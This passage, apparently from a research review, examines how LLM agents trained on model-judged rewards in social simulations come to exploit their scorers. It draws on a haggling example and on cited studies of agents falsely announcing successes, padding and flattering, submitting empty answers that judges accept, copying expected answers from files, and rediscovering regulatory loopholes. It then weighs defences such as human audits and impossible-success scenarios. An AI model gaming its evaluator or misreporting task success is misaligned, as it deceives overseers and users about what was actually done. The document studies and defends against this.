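Adding dimensions makes a reward harder to game only if a trick that raises one score doesn't also raise the others. Here the same language model gives all three scores after reading the same dialogue, so a warm tone might raise them all. Training on relationship alone produced a goal completion score of 7.24, slightly higher than training on goal completion did. Friendly characters may get more of what they want, or the model may score them too high. None of the three dimensions measures whether Linnea achieved her own goal, so the combined reward still doesn't measure social welfare.

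*SocialRL* (2026) tests the method on the hard set with newer partners, and its results cast doubt on how well the skills transfer.

| Partner | Behaviour cloning | Sotopia-RL | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.17 | 6.92 | +1.75 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.94 | 4.68 | +0.74 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 4.49 | 4.43 | −0.06 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5.11 | 4.34 | −0.77 |

The gain is largest when the partner is the model that the agent was built from, and it disappears with the two strongest partners. Averages varied by about 0.3 to 0.5 points between repeats, so the loss with GPT-5.5 may be partly due to chance. *SocialRL* also proposes a rival method. Still, an agent trained on conversations with itself would show roughly this pattern if it had learned what works on partners like itself.

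### Rewarding progress at each turn

A method from August 2026 scores each remark by how much closer it brings the agent to its goal. In *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* (Wang, Chong and colleagues, 2026), the agent, again Qwen2.5-7B, first writes a short private strategy and then a reply based on it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted as the reward model, marks goal completion from 0 to 10 before and after the reply. If the mark changes from *s* to *s* + *g*, the reward is

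*r* = (*ĝ* + 1)/2, where *ĝ* = *g*/(10 − *s*) if *g* ≥ 0, and *ĝ* = *g*/*s* if *g* < 0.

If Maeve's offer moves her from 5 to 7, *ĝ* is 2/5 and the reward is 0.7. A remark that changes nothing earns 0.5, and one that lowers her from 5 to 4 earns 0.4. Unlike *G* × *A*, this formula gives a harmful remark a lower reward than an empty one. However, it misses delayed effects. If Maeve's friendly question about Linnea's family makes a deal possible ten minutes later, the question may earn only 0.5.

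The reward also depends on small differences between uncertain marks. Wang, Chong and colleagues made eight nearly identical copies of each of 50 dialogues, changing only a space, a punctuation mark or a single word. The variance of the judge's marks across copies of the same dialogue ranged from 0 to 0.6. A variance of 0.6 means a standard deviation of nearly 0.8 points, so a one-point gain could easily be noise.

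To remedy this, they use the goal reward only when the variance of the marks for the eight candidate replies exceeds 0.3. Otherwise, the reward model scores how closely each reply follows the strategy. In both cases, the program lowers the reward of replies that repeat phrases from the agent's previous turn. The threshold worked best in their tests, but it lies inside the range that trivial edits produced, so some differences that pass it will still be noise.

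Strategies earn their own rewards. Claude forecasts how the conversation would end under each strategy and scores that ending from 0 to 5, with up to 2 more points if the strategy contains both an instruction and an aim. Each strategy also gets credit for the progress made by a reply that follows it.

With GPT-4o as partner and judge, the agent scored 8.78 on the full set and 7.65 on the hard set, compared with 8.31 and 7.17 for Sotopia-RL. Much of the agent's performance came from imitating GPT-4o. On the hard set, the untrained model scored 5.91 in the same two-step format, and behaviour cloning on GPT-4o's conversations raised this to 7.11. Reinforcement learning then added 0.54 with all the rewards, but only 0.12 with the goal reward alone.

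Removing Claude's forecast lowered the score from 7.63 to 7.20, about as much as removing the goal reward from the replies (7.21). Removing the strategy-following reward lowered it by only 0.13, and removing the repetition penalty by 0.04. The drop without the forecast fits Sotopia-RL's finding that labels made without hindsight brought no gain. Sotopia-RL's labels use the finished conversation and the other method uses a forecast of how it will end, but both seem to need some information about what happens after the current turn.

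### Training and testing on similar judges

In Sotopia-RL, GPT-4o wrote the conversations that the agent imitated, assigned credit to each utterance, played the partner in the main test and scored the results. Yu and colleagues argue that the agent must have learned more than imitation could teach, because it scored higher than GPT-4o. But unlike GPT-4o, the agent had been trained on GPT-4o's scores, so it could have scored higher by learning what GPT-4o rewards, without being any better at negotiating.

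The improvement isn't just a quirk of GPT-4o, because GPT-4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and a larger Qwen model also scored the agent higher for goal completion than the behaviour-cloned model, by 0.86 to 1.49 points. But the judges may all favour long, considerate replies, and the agent's utterances averaged 77 words, about twice the length of the behaviour-cloned model's. Human ratings are better evidence. They rose by 0.48 from SOTOPIA-π to the final agent, about half the 0.97 rise in GPT-4o's scores.

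Wang, Chong and colleagues trained on Claude's marks and tested on GPT-4o's to prevent reward hacking. This helps with one model's oddities but not with flaws in the rubric, because their prompt for goal completion closely follows SOTOPIA's and the forecasting prompt takes off points for problems on each of the other six dimensions. They also had three linguistics students pick the best strategies and replies for 50 dialogue contexts, and the students preferred the full method. However, the alternatives were versions of the same method that trained its two stages one after the other, and judgments of single replies don't show whether the agent got better results from a whole conversation.

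The most direct case of circular evaluation is *One Model, All Roles* (2026), which describes a model that learns by playing every character in a conversation. GPT-5 scores each participant on all seven SOTOPIA dimensions, and the combined score is the reward at the end of the episode. GPT-5-Chat then does all the SOTOPIA evaluation. A higher test score shows that training worked in the narrow sense of raising its target quantity. The paper's abstract lists reward hacking among the practical problems.

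Gehrmann's warning about using the same measure for training and testing applies here. A judge whose scores match people's on ordinary transcripts may still misjudge transcripts from agents trained to maximize its scores.

### Causes and plausible explanations

The attributions agree fairly well with human ratings. Four annotators rated the utterances in 20 dialogues, and GPT-4o's ratings correlated with theirs at 0.64 to 0.77, somewhat lower than the annotators' correlations with each other, which were 0.72 to 0.93. Labels from GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and even the small Qwen2.5-7B also agreed with each other, with rank correlations above 0.7.

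But a person reading a transcript sees only one version of events, as the model does. Suppose Linnea had decided before she arrived to buy at any price under 2 coins. Maeve's closing offer would look decisive to every reader, even though almost any offer would have worked. The goal prompt makes this mistake more likely, because it reserves the highest rating for the utterance most relevant to the goal. If the labels often contain this mistake, the reward model will learn it too.

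*SAVOIR* (2026), by Feng, Jiang and colleagues, replaces the model's attributions with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing up a joint result. The Shapley value of a remark is the amount it adds to the result, averaged over all the orders in which the remarks could be added. Suppose Maeve would score 2 if she said nothing, 2 with an apology alone, 6 with an offer alone and 9 with both. The apology adds 0 if it comes first and 3 if it comes second, so its value is 1.5. The offer adds 4 or 7, so its value is 5.5. The two values add up to the whole gain of 7, and the apology gets credit for making the offer more effective.

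Five expert annotators found *SAVOIR*'s credit fairer in 67.1% of comparisons and the baseline's fairer in 15.7%, but this measures only how fair the credit seems to readers. Computing Shapley values also requires simulating or estimating the results of conversations that never took place, such as one with the offer but without the apology. Errors in those results make the credit less accurate.

Researchers can test whether a remark has a causal effect by replacing it with a neutral one and rerunning the rest of the conversation many times with each version. If goal marks vary between reruns with a standard deviation of 2 points, measuring one remark's effect to within half a point takes about 120 reruns of each version, or roughly 2,400 in total for an agent that speaks ten times. Checking the attributions as a whole would take far fewer reruns. Researchers could replace a few hundred remarks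 from different conversations, rerun each conversation once or twice, and see whether replacing remarks with high attributions lowers the result more, on average, than replacing those with low ones.

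## How agents come to exploit the scorer, and what limits it

An agent exploits the scorer, intentionally or not, when its score rises but the behaviour the score should measure doesn't improve. This can happen within one episode, because the game master and the scorer both read the agent's words, and either may treat a confident claim of success as actual success. It can also happen over many episodes, because designers or a training algorithm keep whatever scores well. If the scorer wrongly credits a remark, an agent trained on its scores will learn to make that remark more often.

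### Claiming success within an episode

Suppose Maeve answers Linnea's ambiguous "I suppose that's fair" with "Then it's settled, one and a quarter coins. A pleasure doing business with you." No money has changed hands and Linnea has said nothing new, but the transcript now contains a plain statement that the two have a deal. A scorer whose judgment would have been uncertain after Linnea's line may now record a deal.

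A game master can turn such a claim into a fact. If Maeve tries the action "Maeve takes Linnea's payment and hands her the apple", the game master should let Linnea decide whether to pay. If it instead writes that she paid, the program moves the coins, and even a perfect scorer will record a sale that Linnea never accepted.

Both dangers are inferences from how these simulations work. The closest direct measurement comes from simulated customer service. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, analysed 9,876 conversations in which an agent helped a simulated customer of an airline, a shop or a telecom company. After each conversation, a program compared the company's database with the state it should have reached. The agent failed in 1,730 of them, and Advani sorted these failures by the agent's closing message. In a false success, the agent says it has done the job,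 for example that a refund has gone through.

| Setting | Failures | False successes | Admitted failures | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Shop | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

Five model judges then read a sample of transcripts and decided whether the agent had completed its task. Advani measured them by AUROC, here the probability that a judge rates a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one. The score is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect judgement. No judge scored above 0.65 with any prompt. When an agent used the vocabulary of success, the judges rated the task 0.27 to 0.36 points more complete, whether or not the agent had succeeded.

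Confident wording can't be the whole explanation. When Advani deleted everything the agent had said, the judges had to work out from the database calls whether the right records had changed, and they still did badly, staying at or below 0.65. The judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current models may do better.

In the telecom setting, where the customer could also check the state of things, agents hardly ever claimed a success they hadn't achieved. Advani warns that one such setting can't prove the checking made the difference, but the result is another reason to have the game master require Linnea's explicit acceptance.

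### Selecting for the scorer's mistakes

Choosing agents by score favours those the scorer overrates, even when nobody is trying to fool it. Suppose a designer tests 16 versions of an agent. Each version's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point. On average, the version with the highest score will score 2.5 points above the mean, but its true quality will be only 1.25 points above the mean because half of its lead is error.

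If a scoring error is due to chance, a second round of episodes will reveal it. But if the scorer misclassifies courteous refusals as deals more often than blunt ones, the second round will repeat the error, and further selection will make the agents increasingly courteous.

In an early social example, *SOTOPIA-π* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) trained Mistral-7B, a small model now long out of date, to play SOTOPIA's characters. The model first learned to imitate conversations between GPT-4 agents that GPT-4 had also scored highly for goal completion. It then trained on conversations with itself, using the fifth that GPT-4 scored highest for each task. In the final test, GPT-4 and people both rated 28 conversations per agent from the hard scenarios.

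| Agent | GPT-4's mark for goal completion | People's mark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, untrained | 3.25 | 2.89 | 0.36 |
| Trained on its own conversations only | 3.96 | 3.32 | 0.64 |
| Trained on GPT-4's conversations only | 4.82 | 3.55 | 1.27 |
| Trained on both | 5.71 | 4.29 | 1.42 |
| GPT-4 | 5.89 | 5.25 | 0.64 |

Training Mistral on GPT-4's conversations and then on its own raised its score from GPT-4 by 2.46 points and its score from human raters by 1.40. GPT-4 rated the trained agent almost level with itself, but human raters put it nearly a point behind GPT-4. Most of the gap between the two increases appeared when Mistral imitated GPT-4, before it practised on its own, so it may have learned the manner of a successful GPT-4 negotiator faster than the skill. The human scores are imprecise because they cover only 28 conversations per agent, and they show no statistically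 significant difference between the trained agent and either the untrained model or GPT-4.

Selection can act on prompts as well as on a model's weights. This matters for events like the Concordia Contest, where teams could change only the code around a fixed model. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes months of running systems in which one language model rewrites an agent's prompt and the program keeps the versions that score better. The agents reviewed contracts and code, which isn't a social setting. In one case, the rewritten prompt made the agent begin every explanation with terms that the judge scored highly. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, although the agent was no better at finding faulty clauses. A negotiating agent prompted to mention fairness in every line might raise its score in the same way.

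### Padding and agreement in everyday dialogue

Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026), in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, studied ordinary conversation, which is closer to social simulation but has no goals or payoffs. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, to predict what a person would say next. In one version of the training, a judge, also Qwen2.5-3B, rewarded each reply for having the same meaning and including the same information as the person's real reply. In the other version there was no judge, and the model was trained to make the real reply more probable.

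The judge's scores rose throughout training, to about 1.4 out of 2 when the model answered directly and 1.8 when it reasoned first. Two annotators then chose between 100 of each model's replies and the real ones, without knowing which was which. A model whose replies were as good as the real ones would win about half the time. The middle column of the table shows how probable the real replies were under each model, where values closer to zero mean more probable.

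| Training | Mean log-probability of the real reply | Wins against the real reply |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Judge's reward, direct answers | −4.4 | 0% |
| Judge's reward, reasoning first | −10.2 | 0% |
| Imitation of real replies | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Real replies made more probable, reasoning first | −1.24 | 49.75% |

The judge-trained models wrote very long replies, reaffirmed what the other person had said, asked needless questions and repeated recent lines word for word. Some put several alternative replies in brackets, presumably because one of them might match. Gandhi and colleagues filtered out some of the simpler tricks and added a reward based on length, but new tricks appeared.

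Before training, the small judge's scores correlated at above 0.5 with those of Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, so comparing the two on ordinary replies gave little sign that the small judge could be exploited. The tricks worked less well on Claude, but Gandhi and colleagues couldn't afford to train against it. Their result therefore shows only that tricks learned on a weak judge transfer poorly to a strong one. Training against Claude might have produced tricks that work on it.

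An agent might also raise its social score by padding its replies or constantly agreeing. An agent that keeps telling Linnea how much it values her opinion might gain marks for relationship and believability without conceding anything on price.

### Predicting which flaw an agent will exploit

Most judges have many flaws, and agents don't learn to exploit them all during training. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested whether researchers can predict which flaw an agent will exploit first. They used mathematics problems, where a rule-based checker hidden from the agent could determine whether an answer was correct. The agent's only reward came from a model judge that compared its answer with the correct one. Such judges sometimes accept answers with no content, and Lyu and colleagues studied 14 kinds, including a lone curly bracket, the words "Thought process:"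 and a bare assurance that the answer is correct.

Training can reinforce an empty answer only if the agent produces it and the judge rewards it. Lyu and colleagues call the expected number of such rewards per training step the exposure:

exposure = *N* × *p* × *f*,

where *N* is the number of answers per step (256 in their runs), *p* is the share of the agent's answers that are of this kind, and *f* is the share of these that the judge accepts. Suppose 2% of an agent's answers are empty assurances and the judge accepts 60% of them, while 0.5% are lone brackets and the judge accepts 90%. The assurances earn about 3.1 undeserved rewards per step and the brackets about 1.2. The agent should therefore exploit the assurances first, although brackets fool the judge more often.

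To measure exploitation, Lyu and colleagues had the agent answer each of 100 test problems twice after every ten training steps. They counted the wrong answers of a given kind that the judge still accepted. If the share of these answers rose by at least 5 percentage points and stayed there at the next check, they considered the agent to be exploiting that flaw in the judge.

The agent, Qwen2.5-1.5B, gave empty answers in only 19 of 174,760 attempts, so Lyu and colleagues added such answers to its fine-tuning data. They made up about a quarter of the examples in most runs. Exploitation then occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs. Exposure correctly identified the first flaw exploited in all 12, while the judge's acceptance rate alone identified it in 6 and the agent's habits alone in 2. In six further runs, the researchers added only two kinds of empty answer, in 3% to 3.8% of the examples, and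 exposure was correct every time.

Agents did not exploit the judge in any of the three runs where nobody had planted anything, or in any run with xVerify, a small specialised judge that accepted each empty answer on at most 0.4% of problems. There was also no exploitation in the 12 runs on easy problems, even though some used the same judges that agents exploited on hard ones.

The training method, GRPO, explains much of the difference between easy and hard problems, because a reward counts for more when few other answers in the group earn one. In a group of eight answers of which the judge accepts a share *q*, each accepted answer gets an advantage of

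√(7(1 − *q*)/(8*q*)).

The judges that agents exploited accepted roughly 20% of early answers to hard problems and 64% of those to easy ones. The formula gives 1.87 for the hard problems and 0.70 for the easy ones, so one undeserved reward reinforces the agent's behavior more than twice as strongly on a hard problem as on an easy one. The same could happen when an agent haggles with a stubborn merchant, because if honest deals are rare, an episode that the scorer mistakes for a deal will score well above the rest of its group.

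These numbers come from one small agent and planted flaws, so they don't show how often social agents would exploit a scorer on their own. The prediction method should carry over more easily. Before training, a designer could sample Maeve's conversations and count how often she announces a deal that Linnea hasn't accepted, and how often the scorer counts it as a real deal. Lyu and colleagues needed only 4,000 sampled answers for each set of problems, about 5% of what one training run produces. But they knew which 14 flaws to look for and had a ground-truth checker, whereas in Fruitville people might have to label the episodes.

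### What each defence prevents and what it costs

No single measure stops all of these failures.

| Defence | Failure it answers | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions instead of overall marks | A pleasant or confident manner raises the score | Somebody has to write the questions, which miss what nobody foresaw |
| State kept in code | A claim passes for an event | Actions outside the coded variables don't count |
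| A separate judge for testing | The agent has learned one model's quirks | A second model, which also needs checking against people |
| Held-out scenarios | The agent or its prompt fits only familiar scenarios | New scenarios and rules, which lose their value once teams have seen them |
| Stronger judges | The scorer misreads what happened | A higher price for every episode or remark scored |
| Human audits of high scores | All the model judges make the same mistake | About 10 to 15 minutes of reading per episode |

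The best evidence for asking the scorer factual questions comes from simulated institutions. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, a model translates each written strategy into actions from a fixed list, and preset rules determine their effects. The agent sees neither the list nor the rules. People accepted 89.8% of a sample of the recorded actions as a reasonable reading of the strategy. The trained agent also couldn't reliably tell which of two plans would score higher, which suggests that it hadn't simply learned what the scorer rewards. But a precise question doesn't help a model that can't find the answer in the record. One of Advani's prompts told the judges to check five concrete criteria, and they still couldn't separate real from false successes.

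Keeping the state in code would have exposed Advani's false refunds immediately, because the database shows whether the money moved. But agents exploit computed scores too. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and found that agents took them in 57.1% of runs, with rates for individual models ranging from about 21% to 76%. Wahi's contract agents found old result files, copied the expected answers and scored 100%, compared with 68.1% without access to the files. These rates probably overstate the danger in a simulated village, because an agent that can only talk to merchants has far fewer ways to manipulate its own score.

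Even so, the code around a scorer needs care. One of Wahi's programs recorded a rating of 3 out of 5 whenever it couldn't read a judge's answer. When the model rewriting the judge's prompt produced one with no scoring criteria, the judge's answers became unreadable. The default 3s happened to be closer to the reference scores than the judge's real ratings had been, so the program kept the broken prompt. In a haggling simulation, a default price for unreadable answers could reward an agent for being hard to understand.

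A separate judge is easy to add and catches tricks that work on only one model. It can still miss overmarking. Sotopia-RL's gains held up with other judges but were much smaller in people's marks. Yu and colleagues found that GPT-4o's marks correlated better with people's for their final agent (0.866) than for the SOTOPIA-π agent (0.674), even though GPT-4o overmarked the final agent by more. A judge can therefore tell an agent's better conversations from its worse ones and still overrate the agent. To catch this, researchers have to compare the judge's average marks with people's, as well as the correlation.

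Held-out scenarios can reveal that agents generalize poorly, as when contestants' agents scored lower in the Concordia Contest's final evaluation, but they offer little protection against a flawed judge. The SOTOPIA-π agent was tested on tasks that weren't in its training, and GPT-4 still overrated it because GPT-4 had also been the judge during training.

Scorers also need to be tested on cases that weren't used to tune them. Wahi tuned a judge of code quality until it gave the same score as human experts on 80% of 15 software projects. With the same prompt, it matched the reference scores on only 51.9% of the full set of 54, which implies about 41% agreement on the 39 projects not used for tuning. Part of the drop may come from the reference scores, since people scored only the first 15 projects and a model calibrated on those scores supplied the rest. But a designer who tunes a scorer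 on a few haggling transcripts and reports its accuracy on the same transcripts will probably overestimate it too.

The held-out test set also has to be large enough. Wahi split 100 contract cases into 81 for tuning and 19 for testing, and one round of prompt changes raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on the tuning cases and 10.5 points on the test cases, which is decent evidence of real improvement. Most of the other test sets had between four and eight cases, so a single case could move the result by 12 to 25 points.

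A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor guide to how well it resists exploitation. Lyu and colleagues compared a judge with a version of it that had extra training in checking answers. The version with extra training was more accurate (97.9% against 93.3%), but agents exploited it in all three runs on hard problems and exploited the original in only one. The extra training had made it more willing to accept brackets and "Thought process:" as answers. No agent exploited xVerify, the smallest judge.

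Cost matters because training needs so many scores. Each of Lyu and colleagues' runs required 76,800 scores. A designer may be able to afford the strongest model for a final test of a few hundred episodes but not for training.

Rewriting the judge's instructions is easier, but four rounds of stricter definitions and extra rules did not raise the agreement between Wahi's code judge and the reference scores. Agreement then rose from 42.6% to 51.9% when the judge used the same criteria but wrote its reasons before its score. SOTOPIA's scorer already writes its reasons first.

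Human audits are the only defence in the table that can catch a mistake shared by every model. A person discovered Wahi's broken prompt, and human ratings showed that GPT-4 scored too generously in *SOTOPIA-π*. Reading the highest-scoring episodes uses limited time efficiently, because selection favours them. If 5% of an agent's top episodes contain a false success, a random sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one. At SOTOPIA's pace, reading that sample takes 10 to 15 hours. Auditors should also read some episodes chosen at random from the full set, because high-scoring episodes can't show which honest agents the scorer underrates.

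A model could choose suspicious episodes for people to read. *EvilGenie* (2025) tested this in programming, where GPT-5 raised one false alarm on unambiguous problems and missed no known cheating. Many judges missed cases on a problem with a faulty test, where what counted as cheating was debatable. This is often debatable in social episodes too, so a model would probably be better at finding invented payments than manipulative charm.

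Another easy check is a scenario in which success is impossible. One of Wahi's contract cases accidentally required the agent to report a full stop as a serious violation. No honest agent would do that, so perfect scores revealed which agents were exploiting the scorer. In Fruitville, the designer could set the cost of an apple at 3 coins and its resale value at 1. At any price *p*, Maeve gains *p* − 3 and Linnea gains 1 − *p*, which add up to −2. If a scorer reports that both merchants profited, the designer knows without reading the transcript that the report is wrong.

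### Why scenario-specific rules cut both ways

A rule written for one scenario leaves the scorer less to decide, so a persuasive agent has less to influence. For example, Maeve's compliments can't change *p* − 1. A flaw in the rule also affects only that scenario, while a general rubric that overrates politeness does so in every scenario.

An agent can satisfy an exact rule without doing what the rule's author wanted. Suppose Maeve and Linnea agree on a price of 1.25 coins, but Maeve proposes that Linnea pay 2 coins and take 0.75 back as a gift. Both end up with the same number of coins as under the plain deal, but a formula based only on the price credits Maeve with a gain of 1 coin instead of 0.25. To prevent this, someone has to think of side payments and make the formula account for them.

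*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* shows how readily models learn to find such gaps during training. The researchers rebuilt 32 real regulations as they stood before lawmakers closed known loopholes. Models trained to raise their score under these rules rediscovered an average of 61% of those loopholes, without being told to look for them. Each time a strategy succeeded, the system added a rule against it, and the models moved on to subtler ones. Similarly, on a smaller scale, when Lyu and colleagues blocked the first flaw an agent had exploited, the agent exploited another only 10 or 20 steps later, in a run of 300.

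Using ten rules instead of one also means each rule gets less testing. Suppose people can label 500 episodes, and a rule has a flaw that shows up in 1% of episodes. If all 500 test that rule, the chance of seeing the flaw at least once is over 99%. If the rule gets only 50 because the episodes are split evenly among ten rules, the chance is about 39%. Past experience can't help with new rules, because nobody has tried to exploit them yet.

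Designers can reduce this problem by using the same factual questions across scenarios and tailoring only the arithmetic. "Did the buyer hand over the money?" and "Did anything else change hands?" suit every kind of haggling, so designers can test them with labels from all the haggling scenarios. The formulas would still differ, but a programmer can check those on invented sales, including one with a gift of 0.75 coins.
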